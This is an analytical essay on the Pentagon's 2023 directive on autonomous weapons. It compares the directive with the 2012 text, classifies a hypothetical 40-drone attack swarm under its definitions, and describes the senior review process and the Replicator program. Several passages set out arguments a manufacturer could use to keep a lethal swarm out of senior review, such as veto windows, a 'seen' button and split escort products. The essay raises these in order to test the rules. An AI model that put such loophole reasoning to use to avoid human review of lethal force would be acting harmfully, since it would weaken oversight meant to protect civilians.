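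The rule still depends on intention. Just Security observed that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If doctrine forbids units to use a weapon's autonomous mode, it is unclear whether the weapon is still "intended to function" in that mode. The flow chart is somewhat more lenient, because its test is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. But the chart is only an aid, and the policy paragraph should prevail. It is hard to argue that nobody intended a weapon to have an autonomous setting if the operator's menu includes one.

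Developers also can't avoid the review by adding autonomy later, because a weapon modified to become autonomous needs senior approval unless it fits an exemption. Human Rights Watch thought the new rules on modifications might address an old complaint about armed drones, which had escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The rules also partly address Gubrud's warning that a trivial change could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Engineers may still find the change trivial, but the 2023 text makes clear that the modified weapon needs its own approval.

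The Pentagon revised two definitions on which the distinction depends. The 2012 text used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 text defined it, which Scharre considered the most significant clarification in the document. In 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite within 90 days, and Just Security argued that it should specify how tightly bounded such a group must be.

The second change, to the definition of "target selection", is less helpful. In 2012 the term meant the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which plainly describes a decision. In 2023 it became the "identification" of a target "for engagement". Semi-autonomous software may identify potential targets, so the new word makes it harder to distinguish selecting a target from identifying a potential one. "For engagement" probably preserves the original meaning, but the 2023 wording would better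 suit someone arguing that an operator had selected a target without deciding anything.

### The missing rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets when their communications degraded or failed. The 2023 directive has no direct equivalent. Its paragraph on semi-autonomous weapons does not mention communications, and degraded communications appear only in the glossary, as one possible cause of failure.

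Much of the old rule survives indirectly. Under either version of the directive, a jammed drone may still destroy the target its operator selected. But a drone programmed to look for other targets when it loses contact can select its own targets, so it is an autonomous weapon and loses the semi-autonomous exemption, even if that behavior is called a fallback.

But the 2012 rule was a specific instruction to designers. The Department of Defense then required senior approval for "autonomous or semi-autonomous" weapons outside the exempt uses, so a semi-autonomous drone without the safeguard would have needed it. The 2023 directive requires that approval only for autonomous weapons. The general rules on testing and safety now cover a drone that was not intended to select targets but might do so through a fault when its signal degrades.

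One of those rules requires a weapon to finish each engagement within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. This covers a drone that follows a truck outside the drone's assigned area or is still circling after its time has run out. If the drone has also lost its link to the operator, it can't obtain input and must end the engagement.

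Losing the link does not by itself trigger this duty. A drone still inside its area and time limit may carry on while the enemy jams it, if its commander intended that. But a commander could make a working link one of the operational constraints, and the drone would then have to stop when the link failed. In 2012 the Pentagon limited what a semi-autonomous drone could do without a link, whatever its commander preferred, but in 2023 it left more of that choice to commanders and designers.

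The revision tightened this duty by changing one word. In 2012, a weapon that could not finish an engagement in time had to "seek" more operator input before continuing, and in 2023 it has to "obtain" that input. A drone that requests input and receives no reply would have met the 2012 wording but does not meet the 2023 wording. It therefore can't continue an engagement past its limits without a reply, even if its operator normally has only a veto. The duty doesn't require a reply for an attack that is still within its limits.

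The press release did not mention that the lost-communications rule had been removed, possibly as a byproduct of reorganizing the exemptions. The Pentagon did have reasons to want more freedom when communications are lost. Horowitz later wrote that the war in Ukraine had shown that AI-enabled weapons are necessary, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems. In the CSIS interview, he agreed with Gregory Allen's suggestion that a remotely piloted weapon with a jammed link is either useless or autonomous.

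### Where a weapon may fight, and how sure the Pentagon must be

The 2023 directive added a geographic limit to the earlier text, which had limited engagements only in time. Scharre concluded that the department "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". Human Rights Watch, though generally critical of the revision, considered the added constraints a positive development. They are an improvement, but the directive sets no maximum area or duration. It ties both to what commanders and operators intend, and a commander may intend a drone to search a whole province for a day. Scharre's conclusion is true only in the sense that someone has to choose limits on area and duration.

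Several critics paid more attention to a phrase about testing. The 2012 text required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated, finish their engagements within limits and resist failure. The 2023 text requires these measures to "provide sufficient confidence" of this, which Scharre called a softer requirement. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, noted that the phrase appears six times in the new text and never in the old one. He took it as a message to weapons designers that they could expect approval if they methodically checked off the directive's requirements.

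Klare's count is correct, but it supports less than he suggests. Only the first of the six uses directly replaces "ensure". Four others appear in new requirements to monitor weapons for changes in their design or surroundings that call for further testing, so there the Pentagon was adding an obligation. The last concerns how the department's chief weapons tester evaluates a system, for which the 2012 text already required only "sufficient" testing. The word "ensure" also remains at the start of the section on testing, which has the same aim of making weapons function as anticipated.

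"Ensure" also probably never meant much, because testing can't guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy trying to confuse it. "Sufficient confidence" describes more accurately what tests provide, but the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient, and the officials who want the weapon may be the ones who decide.

The revised definition of failure has a similar effect. Under it, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch objected that never engaging may be the right answer for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control. Its underlying objection is to permitting such weapons at all, which the 2012 text also did.

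### A clarification or a green light

Klare, then a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, told Breaking Defense that the revision was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know which steps to take and which criteria to meet. Scharre agreed that the 2012 text had left people unsure how to begin a review. Horowitz gave a similar account in the CSIS interview, calling the revision "mostly a good governance move" and saying that some people inside the department had believed that autonomous weapons were forbidden. If officials were holding back because of a ban that did not exist, a clearer text would encourage them to build more weapons, even without changing any rule.

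Klare and the Pentagon could therefore both be right about most of the document. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also found that it added clarity and did not make substantial changes. But that description is wrong for networked defense and for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, where the Pentagon removed a requirement for senior approval. These exemptions are better evidence for Klare's conclusion than the phrase about confidence or the flow chart he relied on. The new rule on autonomous modes is evidence against his conclusion, because it makes the semi-autonomous exemption harder to get.

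Human Rights Watch wrote that the directive "revises, but does not radically change" the 2012 policy. It correctly noted that the Pentagon had loosened the rules for weapons aimed at equipment. However, it described the local-defense exemption as applying to semi-autonomous systems, when it applies to supervised autonomous ones. It also did not discuss the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which loosened the rules the most.

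Human Rights Watch also feared that the new definition of an unintended engagement would lead the department to disregard unintended harm to anything other than the target. The 2012 directive defined it as a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and the 2023 directive changed this to force "against" them. An official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The rest of the 2023 definition, which Human Rights Watch did not quote, still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the change is smaller than the group feared.

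Human Rights Watch also objected to the removal of the word "control" from several passages. The official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. In the passage that Human Rights Watch cited, the 2012 text referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning hijacking, which the 2023 text covers elsewhere as interference by unauthorized parties. The word remains in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which still requires that "operator control is retained over the decision to select" targets. An attack swarm with a veto window must meet that requirement if its makers want to call it semi-autonomous.

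The Pentagon kept the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre thought changing this wording would have been very significant, because the United States had built its position at the United Nations around it. Human Rights Watch complained that after ten years the Pentagon had not explained what level is appropriate or who decides.

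## Classifying an attack swarm by how its operator decides

Suppose an Army brigade gives 40 armed drones ninety minutes to destroy armored vehicles in a 5-by-5-kilometer area. Each drone carries one warhead and destroys itself when it strikes. Shared software combines their camera footage and assigns the attacks. The operator's role in those attacks can take several forms. Some make the swarm a semi-autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon buys through its ordinary procedures, and others make it an autonomous weapon, which needs the senior review.

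The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding which weapons need that review. It has four yes-or-no questions, and a single yes sends the weapon to ordinary purchasing. One question covers weapons that closely resemble something the senior officials have already approved, and weapons the military intends to use only as semi-autonomous. Two cover supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend either bases and platforms with people on them or uncrewed vehicles. The remaining question covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. If every answer is no, the weapon goes to the senior officials, and if they refuse it, nobody may develop or field it.

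A new swarm that carries explosive warheads into enemy territory is lethal and isn't defending a base or a crewed vehicle, so it can avoid the review only by being purely semi-autonomous or by defending uncrewed vehicles. Supervision appears on the chart only in the two questions about defense, so supervision alone doesn't exempt a swarm from review.

| How the swarm works | Category under the 2023 text | Senior review? |
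|---|---|---|
| The operator picks each vehicle | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator designates one observed formation | Semi-autonomous, as long as the drones attack only that formation | No |
| The swarm proposes targets and waits for approval | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The swarm announces targets and strikes after 20 seconds of silence | Autonomous; operator-supervised if the veto works | Yes |
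| The swarm can switch between approval and veto | Autonomous in one of its modes | Yes |
| The swarm waits for approval but fires on air defenses to protect itself | Autonomous in self-defense | Probably; a purely defensive version might be exempt |
| The swarm loses its link during a countdown and strikes anyway | Autonomous; probably not operator-supervised | Yes |

These answers treat the drones and their software as one weapon system. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a target assignment from the shared software is not a selection by an operator. This answers a manufacturer who might object that no single drone picks its own target because each flies where the software sends it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also found that military doctrine and legal scholarship generally take a weapon system to include the computing, control equipment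 and communications links that the weapon needs to work.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that officials still focus mainly on the drone, and that the Pentagon should extend the definition to any software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. The existing wording seems adequate for these 40 drones because their software only runs the swarm. It is less clear how the wording applies to a command network that serves a whole army and passes each target to the closest weapon.

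### The operator picks a vehicle or a formation

In the simplest arrangement, the operator watches the drones' video, taps one vehicle and orders an attack on it. The software chooses which drone strikes and when, and can send another after the same vehicle if the first misses. A semi-autonomous weapon may do all of this because the operator has selected the individual target.

Picking vehicles one at a time is slow with 40 drones in the air. The operator could instead designate a whole formation, such as ten tanks photographed by a scout aircraft, and let the software decide which drone attacks which tank. The swarm is still semi-autonomous, because the directive gives a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group, and the operator does not have to select each tank. Ukraine divided the work similarly in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 drone attack on airfields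 deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while software on the drones could prioritize targets and correct the flight path after the radio signal failed.

The formation may change before the drones arrive. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, the brigade launches the swarm twenty minutes after the sighting. In that time, a tank driving at 30 kilometers an hour could cover 10 kilometers, twice the width of the box. By the time the drones arrive, some of the ten tanks may have left, and tanks from other units may have driven in. If the drones find fourteen tanks, the operator selected at most ten of them. A picture of a tank under a tree may not show which formation it came from.

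The classification should depend on what connects each tank to the original sighting. If a surveillance drone has followed the tanks the whole way, they are still the ones the operator selected, however far apart they are. If the drones have only a description and a search area, they are hunting for a type of tank, and the 2023 text excludes a type of target from the definition of a specific target group. Just Security suggests more cautiously that the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. It also says it is unclear whether the commander who approved that order would be responsible if the swarm then violated the law of armed conflict.

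That law gives another reason to treat the scattered tanks as a fresh selection. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and Sari argues that this duty concerns the actual object under attack, not its category. On that reading, a commander who verified ten tanks on a farm track has not verified the fourteen that the drones found later. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* adds that an operator who preselects a target can complete the verification before launching the weapon, but cannot do so if the weapon selects the target.

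The directive's clause on homing missiles supports the same conclusion. It requires crews to rely on tactics to keep other objects out of the seeker's view. A drone that turns on its seeker above a parked column can meet that condition, but a drone searching 25 square kilometers for tanks that have had more than twenty minutes to move probably cannot.

Designers could keep the swarm semi-autonomous by having the drones report that the formation has broken up and wait for the operator to choose again. If the software instead has the drones keep hunting for targets, officials can discover this before buying the swarm and should treat it as an autonomous mode.

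A commander might try to avoid the problem by defining the target group as every armored vehicle in the box during the next ninety minutes. This is narrower than "any tank", so it is not quite the general class that the text rules out. But the directive's examples are all "particular" groups, and a commander who draws a 25-square-kilometer box may not know whether it holds thirty vehicles or none, so the software would have to find them and single them out. The commander would have a better case with a fenced depot where a satellite had photographed twenty parked tanks that morning.

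### The swarm proposes and the operator approves

The drones could also search the box themselves and propose each armored vehicle they find to the operator. "Armored vehicles" is a class of target, but here it only defines what the software looks for. The operator selects an individual target by approving it, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to find potential targets and point them out. The operator could approve six displayed vehicles with one tap, since each is an individual target. Approving in advance any tanks found in the next ten minutes would not count as selecting individual targets, because the operator would not have chosen any particular vehicle.

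Anduril's Altius drones have reportedly worked under an approval scheme. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (2023) describes how the company's Lattice software controlled several aircraft at once. One Altius acted as a decoy for enemy air defenses while another company's drone searched for the radars of surface-to-air missiles. When the searching drone detected signals, the software sent two more Altius drones, one with sensors and one with a warhead, to locate the missile site. A soldier then designated the site as hostile and authorized the strike, and the software sent the sensor drone to check the damage.

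Defense Daily attributed its account of the exercise to Anduril, so the account is better evidence of how the company presents the system than of how units would use it in combat. But the sequence it describes is plainly semi-autonomous, because the software searched and assigned the drones, and a soldier selected the target.

Just Security goes further and concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the military's choice to let it act on its own. That reasoning fits the 2012 directive better than the 2023 version, which has a rule on autonomous modes. The Altius can reportedly carry out the whole mission by itself, but it is not publicly known whether it has an autonomous mode or only the technical capabilities needed for one. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official told civil society groups that staff were "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to determine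 how the directive applied to them. According to Human Rights Watch, the official would not comment on individual weapons.

### Silence as selection

A small change to the software turns the approval scheme into a veto window. The drones find the same vehicles and send the operator the same pictures, but now they attack after 20 seconds unless she objects.

A manufacturer that wanted to avoid the senior review could argue that this swarm is still semi-autonomous. It could say that the operator has training, a clear picture and a working button, and that she chooses the target by doing nothing because she knows the drone will then attack. The 2023 text offers some support, since it requires that "operator control is retained over the decision to select" targets, and the power to block a decision is a kind of control. The manufacturer could also point out that "identification" has replaced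 "determination" in the definition of target selection, and argue that the operator selects a tank merely by recognizing it in the picture.

The definition of an autonomous weapon system defeats this argument, because it covers overridable weapons that "can select and engage targets without further operator input". An operator who sits still for 20 seconds gives the drone no input, even if she has thought hard and agreed with the attack. The drone would have done the same if she had been unconscious. The word "can" also means that the category depends on what the weapon is able to do without her, so it doesn't change from one target to the next according to whether she was paying attention.

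The manufacturer's reading would also make other parts of the directive redundant. Every supervised weapon has an operator who could stop it. If declining to stop an attack counted as selecting the target, any supervised weapon with an attentive operator would be semi-autonomous, including the automatic guns that defend ships. These weapons would then already be exempt from the review, and the Pentagon would have had little reason to write separate exemptions for them or to limit those exemptions to defense.

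The word "identification" doesn't support the argument either, because the software has already identified the vehicle for engagement by the time the picture reaches the operator. That is why the timer is running. Sari notes that to select something ordinarily means to choose it over alternatives according to some criteria. The software has done that by sorting through everything the cameras saw and showing the operator only the vehicle it chose.

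Sari also describes target selection as a process with many stages, in which people and machines gradually narrow a pool of candidates. He argues that selection is not fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because a person chose the category of target. On this view, the operator of the veto swarm took part in the selection by asking for armored vehicles, before any timer started. This does not help the manufacturer, because Sari still counts weapons of this kind as autonomous, and the directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous only if the operator selected the individual target or a specific group.

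The US government's explanation of the definitions further weakens the manufacturer's case. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States wrote that the definitions focus on the fact that people "can rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets", not on how sophisticated the software is. A brigade that uses a 20-second veto relies on its drones in this way, since it expects them to attack vehicles without a person ordering each attack.

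The swarm with a veto window is therefore an autonomous weapon. It is also operator-supervised if the operator can stop an attack in time, which the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 give reason to doubt. The answer to all four questions on the flow chart is no, so the swarm needs the senior review. Extending the window to two minutes might improve supervision but would not change any of the answers.

A design that starts the timer only after the operator taps a button marked "seen" might come closer to escaping the senior review. The swarm could no longer attack without operator input, so it arguably falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. But an operator who acknowledges a message has not necessarily selected a target, so the swarm isn't clearly semi-autonomous either. The paragraph requiring the review covers only autonomous weapons, but under the flow chart this swarm would need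 the review because none of the chart's questions is answered yes.

The classification would depend heavily on what operators understand the button to mean. If they are trained to treat a tap as an order to attack, they are approving each target and then have 20 seconds to cancel. If they understand a tap to mean only that the message arrived, the software is still choosing the targets, and officials would have good reason to insist on a review.

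### Preset rules and the Golden Horde bombs

The Air Force has used a different argument for calling weapons semi-autonomous. Its Golden Horde program modified small guided bombs so that they could communicate after release and divide targets among themselves. An F-16 dropped two of them in the first flight test, on December 15, 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that the bombs contacted each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their software compared the jammer with rules that a mission planner had loaded, determined that it was not the highest priority, and identified the two targets that were. A faulty software load kept the guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, so both bombs struck a preset fail-safe location instead.

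AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous because they obey preset rules of engagement and "only execute based on an approved list of plays". A play is a group behavior that the bombs can switch on or off when certain conditions hold. Neither reason addresses the directive's test, which is whether an operator has selected the individual target or specific target group. Autonomous weapons also follow preset rules. Sari describes the usual assumption that people define a target profile and the weapon compares its sensor data with that profile. If obeying such rules made a weapon semi-autonomous, almost no weapon would count as autonomous.

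The label may still have been right for the first test. If the planner had loaded a list of particular targets, the bombs were only ranking targets that a person had already selected, which a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to do. The label is harder to apply to the second test. According to AFCEA's *Networked Munitions Take Flight*, four bombs identified a "pop-up target" and followed their preset rules, using technology meant to respond to changes without real-time human intervention. A pop-up target is normally one that appears during the mission, so a planner could have specified its type beforehand but probably did not select the target itself.

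*Air Force gearing up for first flight test of Golden Horde munition* (Military Times, 2020) reported that operators still had to tell the weapons where they could and couldn't engage and what to prioritize. The commander of the 40 drones gives similar instructions by drawing a box and ordering the destruction of armored vehicles, but that doesn't make the swarm semi-autonomous. The published accounts of the Golden Horde bombs don't mention a veto, so the bombs appear to have had less supervision in flight than a swarm with a 20-second veto window, even though AFRL called them semi-autonomous.

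The Air Force did not necessarily break any rules. The program was still at the demonstration stage during its final flight test in May 2021, when two F-16s released six bombs (AFRL, 2021). The laboratory did not plan to field the technology on that model of bomb, and the senior review applies only from formal development onward. The 2012 text, then in force, also did not define a specific target group. But a program that wanted to field such bombs under the 2023 text could not rely on the laboratory's explanation.

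### A swarm with both settings

A commander might well want a swarm with both settings, approval for ordinary use and a veto window for when targets appear faster than the operator can deal with them. Under the 2023 text, this swarm needs the senior review even if operators use the approval setting on nearly every mission, because the paragraph on approvals expressly includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. If the senior officials approve both settings, commanders can choose between them within the terms of that approval.

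Approval settings of this kind already exist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a simulation of Anduril's software for combat drones, in which the software requested permission to engage an aircraft and an engineer gave it by voice. Mission planners can set a patrol area and require the drones to get approval before engaging. Planners can presumably also leave out that requirement, so a weapon with this software may have an autonomous mode. The simulation ran with the requirement on, so it doesn't show what the drones would do without it.

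A company that wanted to keep its 40 drones out of the review could remove the veto setting before selling them. Leaving the setting in the menu and forbidding its use in the manual would be riskier because of the 2023 rule on autonomous modes. Restoring the setting through a software update would also require senior approval.

### Firing on air defenses in self-defense

Suppose the swarm waits for approval before it attacks ordinary armored vehicles but fires on air defenses without waiting, because a missile launcher might destroy several drones while the operator was still reading the message. The operator can stop the attacks on air defenses but does not have to approve them. The exemption the Pentagon added in 2023 for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles might cover these attacks. It applies to supervised weapons that attack equipment, and it doesn't require the threat to be local or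 time-critical.

Destroying an anti-aircraft gun that is already shooting at the drones is clearly defense, and destroying a radar that is tracking them is almost as clear a case. A silent launcher near their route has not threatened them yet, but destroying it might still count as defense because the exemption doesn't require an attack to have begun. The argument becomes dangerous when it is applied to ordinary vehicles, because many of them carry machine guns that can shoot down a small drone. If that is enough to make a vehicle a threat, the drones could destroy nearly every vehicle in the box in self-defense. Kallenborn warned about this stretching of "defending" in Breaking Defense, with his example of a robot dog near enemy tanks.

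Officials would have reasons to reject that reading. The exemption covers weapons used "for defending" vehicles, and these drones are near the tanks only because a commander sent them to destroy tanks. It covers only attacks on equipment, which excludes an attack on a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile, who may be just as dangerous to the drones. It is also unclear whether the drones are "vehicles". Each is a warhead that flies once, and the directive calls weapons that home in on a target and explode "munitions". But the directive doesn't define "vehicle", so a manufacturer could still claim the exemption.

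The swarm's two roles also make it harder to exempt from senior review. The semi-autonomous exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode, and this swarm has an autonomous mode for self-defense. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles doesn't cover the swarm's attacks on other armor. On a strict reading, the combined weapon needs the review even though a separate weapon for each role might not. A more lenient official could argue that the directive exempts systems whose intended use falls "within the policies" of the four exempt paragraphs, and that each of the swarm's uses falls within one of them. The strict reading is better because the lenient one makes the words about autonomous modes nearly meaningless here, but the directive doesn't address weapons that combine the two roles.

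A company might get around this by selling two products. One would consist of 34 attack drones that wait for approval, and the other of six escorts that only destroy air defenses threatening the other drones. The escorts could fairly claim the exemption if their operator could stop them in time. Yet armies routinely destroy air defenses to clear the way for an attack. In the 2023 Army exercise, the missile site was itself the target, and a soldier authorized the strike. If officials accepted the escorts as defensive weapons, drones that had received no senior review could carry out the same kind of strike unless someone stopped them.

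### A broken link during the countdown

The swarm with the 20-second veto window might announce a vehicle and then lose its radio link to enemy jamming after 12 seconds. If the operator presses the veto button two seconds later, the command won't arrive. The drone will have six seconds left and will follow whatever rule its designers chose for a lost link.

If the swarm is programmed to strike even when jamming blocks the veto, it probably doesn't qualify as operator-supervised, even if the veto works perfectly the rest of the time. Jamming counts as a failure, and operators must still be able to intervene during failures. The swarm needs a senior review either way because it attacks armored vehicles, but the escort drones could lose their exemption.

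Designers could instead make the drone cancel its attack when the link drops. That preserves the operator's veto but lets the enemy protect its vehicles by jamming the link. Jamming is a smaller problem under the approval scheme, because it blocks new approvals but a drone can still finish an attack the operator has already approved. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles before diving on its target, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, according to Just Security.

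Losing the link therefore doesn't show which kind of weapon a drone is. A 2021 United Nations report on the civil war in Libya described the possible use of Kargu-2 drones against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. As Just Security recounts, some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The drones' Turkish manufacturer, STM, disputed this and states that a human operator performs their precision strikes. The missing connection can't settle the dispute under the directive's definitions, because a disconnected drone could be chasing a truck that an operator picked a minute earlier or one that its software has just found.

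## The senior review and the Replicator drone program

An attack swarm that strikes unless a human vetoes it within 20 seconds needs the approval of three senior officials before the Pentagon can formally develop it, and again before troops can use it in operations. The 2023 directive names those officials and lists what they must verify. It does not require them to tell the public anything, and in 2023 the Pentagon stopped saying whether they had reviewed any weapons.

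### Who submits a weapon and who approves it

The Department of Defense accepts requests to review a swarm only from the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of the department's agencies, so a manufacturer needs one of them as a sponsor. The request goes to the under secretary of defense for policy, marked for the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz directed in 2023.

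The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. All three officials in a review must approve, so any one of them can stop the swarm. The directive sets no deadline for their decision. The Pentagon's general counsel coordinates on whether the weapon is legal but has no vote.

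Formal development starts fairly late in a weapon's life. The largest programs enter it at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product, and others enter it after the preliminary design review that ends the maturing stage. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and the definition expressly covers prototypes. A brigade may therefore fly an experimental swarm in an exercise without approval for fielding, but it needs that approval to use the same drones in war.

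Some swarms may need only one of the two reviews. The directive requires both for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. If a company has already finished the swarm with its own money, the department arguably has no formal development left to approve, and the officials would first examine the swarm shortly before troops received it.

Under the directive, a working group supports the three officials who make the decisions, although DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* described it as heading the reviews. Its members come from six civilian offices, including those of the general counsel and the chief weapons tester, and from four parts of the Joint Staff. The group also advises program managers who are unsure whether their weapon needs a review. Horowitz called it "essentially a clearing house". Experts told Breaking Defense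 (2023) that the group and the flow chart had turned a vague process into one that people could follow. But the group advises program managers only when they ask, and a manager who is confident that a swarm is semi-autonomous has little reason to ask.

An approved weapon must go back for both reviews if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. A swarm approved for attacking armored vehicles in a desert would need new reviews before it could attack trucks in a city. Retraining its image software on new pictures of the same vehicles would probably not require them.

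It is less clear whether cutting the veto window from 20 seconds to five would require a new senior review. The directive does not mention veto windows, but the timer is part of the weapon's algorithms, and operators who could stop a mistaken attack in 20 seconds may not manage it in five. Officials could settle the question in advance by writing a minimum window into the approval. They would have good reason to, because the directive also requires engineers to be able to reprogram the weapon quickly, so its software is likely to change often.

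### What the swarm's developer would have to show

The directive gives the officials two lists of things to verify, one for each review.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what people need to exercise it | A demonstration that the equipment, procedures and training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits | Not listed separately |
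| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | Not listed separately |
| Failures and tampering | The design addresses them | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Interface and training | Not listed separately | Trained operators can understand the controls, and units use the training |
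| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Use of the weapon will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The biggest difference concerns human judgment. Before formal development, the officials verify that the design "incorporates the necessary capabilities" for people to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. A working cancel button counts as a capability even if the operator is too busy to use it. The swarm's developer could probably satisfy the officials with drawings and a plan that explain what the operator sees, how long she has to cancel an attack, how many announcements can reach her at once, and what a drone does if it loses its link.

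Before the swarm is fielded, someone must have demonstrated that the whole arrangement, including the training and tactics, allows that judgment. This calls for a trial with real operators. If every vehicle the drones announce is a valid target, an operator who never vetoes an attack gets a perfect score. Testers would therefore have to plant wrong targets, such as farm machinery or a friendly vehicle, and count how many attacks the operators stop in time. They would also need to run the trial at the fastest rate at which the swarm could announce targets, because seven of the eight mistaken strikes in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came in the busier session.

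The directive does not specify how many planted targets operators must catch. The number depends on what level of judgment is "appropriate", which the directive does not define.

The directive also requires controls that trained operators can easily understand, including which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. With a veto window, the operator must know that doing nothing leads to an attack. Operators can easily forget this if the swarm also has an approval setting, where doing nothing prevents an attack. The required feedback on the system's status should include whether a veto can still reach the drone. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions off, which for a swarm should mean a way to stop all the drones together as well as one attack at a time.

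Before approving the swarm for fielding, the officials must verify that operators and commanders use the training to understand what it can and can't do in realistic conditions, so written manuals alone would not be enough. The commander who sends the drones out may never see the countdown, but also needs to know which vehicles the software tends to confuse.

The developer would show that the drones stay within their assigned area and ninety-minute limit, and that they break off or get an answer from the operator if they can't. The officials judge the risk to non-targets by considering the design and the planned use together. A developer whose software sometimes mistakes tractors for armored vehicles could improve the software, restrict the swarm to places where nobody is farming, or count on the operator to veto attacks on tractors. If the developer counts on the veto, the farmers' safety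 depends on something nobody has demonstrated yet, because the demonstration comes later, before fielding.

The list for the fielding review has no separate item for time and area or for risk to non-targets. The directive's general rules still apply to both, and realistic tests should cover them. But if a company sells the Pentagon a finished swarm that goes through only the fielding review, the three officials would never have to verify either one separately.

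The tests must include an enemy who adapts, and that enemy could also exploit the veto window. By placing twenty plywood guns in a field, the enemy could trigger twenty announcements in a minute, and the operator might then miss an announcement that shows an ambulance. Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning actions nobody designed the system to take, which is a particular worry when dozens of drones react to each other.

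The directive sets no figure for reliability or effectiveness that the swarm has to reach in testing. Officials must verify that the tests "assess" both, consistent with the harm a mistaken attack could do. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it states none.

The design must address failures and tampering from the start. By the time the weapon is fielded, it must have these safeguards and a system for monitoring changes in the environment, the data and the way units use it. For the swarm, a log of announcements, vetoes and strikes could help with this monitoring. If operators vetoed one attack in ten during training but none in a month of combat, the software might have improved, or the operators might have stopped checking the attacks.

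The Pentagon's principles for AI overlap with much of this. The most relevant one requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Finally, lawyers must review whether the swarm complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They do a preliminary review before formal development and complete the review before fielding.

### Replicator and the question of autonomy

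Hicks approved the 2023 directive that January and announced the Replicator initiative on August 28. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems in the air, at sea and elsewhere within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon calls such systems attritable, meaning that commanders can accept losing them. Hicks said Replicator would use existing money and authorities, according to the official news story *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (Department of Defense, 2023). *Move Fast and Scale*, a history that Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, published in June 2026, puts the cost at about $1 billion over two years.

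People soon asked whether Replicator's drones would be autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop reported that Hicks said the program's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. In September 2023, according to MeriTalk, she also said that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop". That statement is compatible with a veto window or with no veto at all, because a commander who launches a swarm is responsible for it even if nobody approves the individual attacks. Public Citizen and a dozen other groups asked the Pentagon to make clear that Replicator would not employ autonomous weapons, but none of Hicks's statements ruled them out.

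The Pentagon released few details about the systems it chose. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists the confirmed selections, which include the Switchblade 600 and Altius-600 drones and two other small aircraft. Officials selected the first group in December 2023, after spending a few months on steps that can take one to two years. Hicks said they did this by running reviews in parallel.

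Replicator could have delivered thousands of systems without any senior review. A Switchblade that attacks only the vehicle its operator picked is semi-autonomous and so does not need the review, and the directive does not cover unarmed scout drones. Whether a review was needed became a more serious question with the second group of systems, which Hicks approved in the summer of 2024. This group emphasized software that would let different kinds of drones work together, and the Pentagon picked seven companies to supply software for autonomy and command. One official said the aim was for systems to collaborate "to create lethal effects" and respond to a changing battlefield. The public descriptions do not show whether the software selects targets itself, which would require the senior review, or only divides targets that an operator has selected among the drones.

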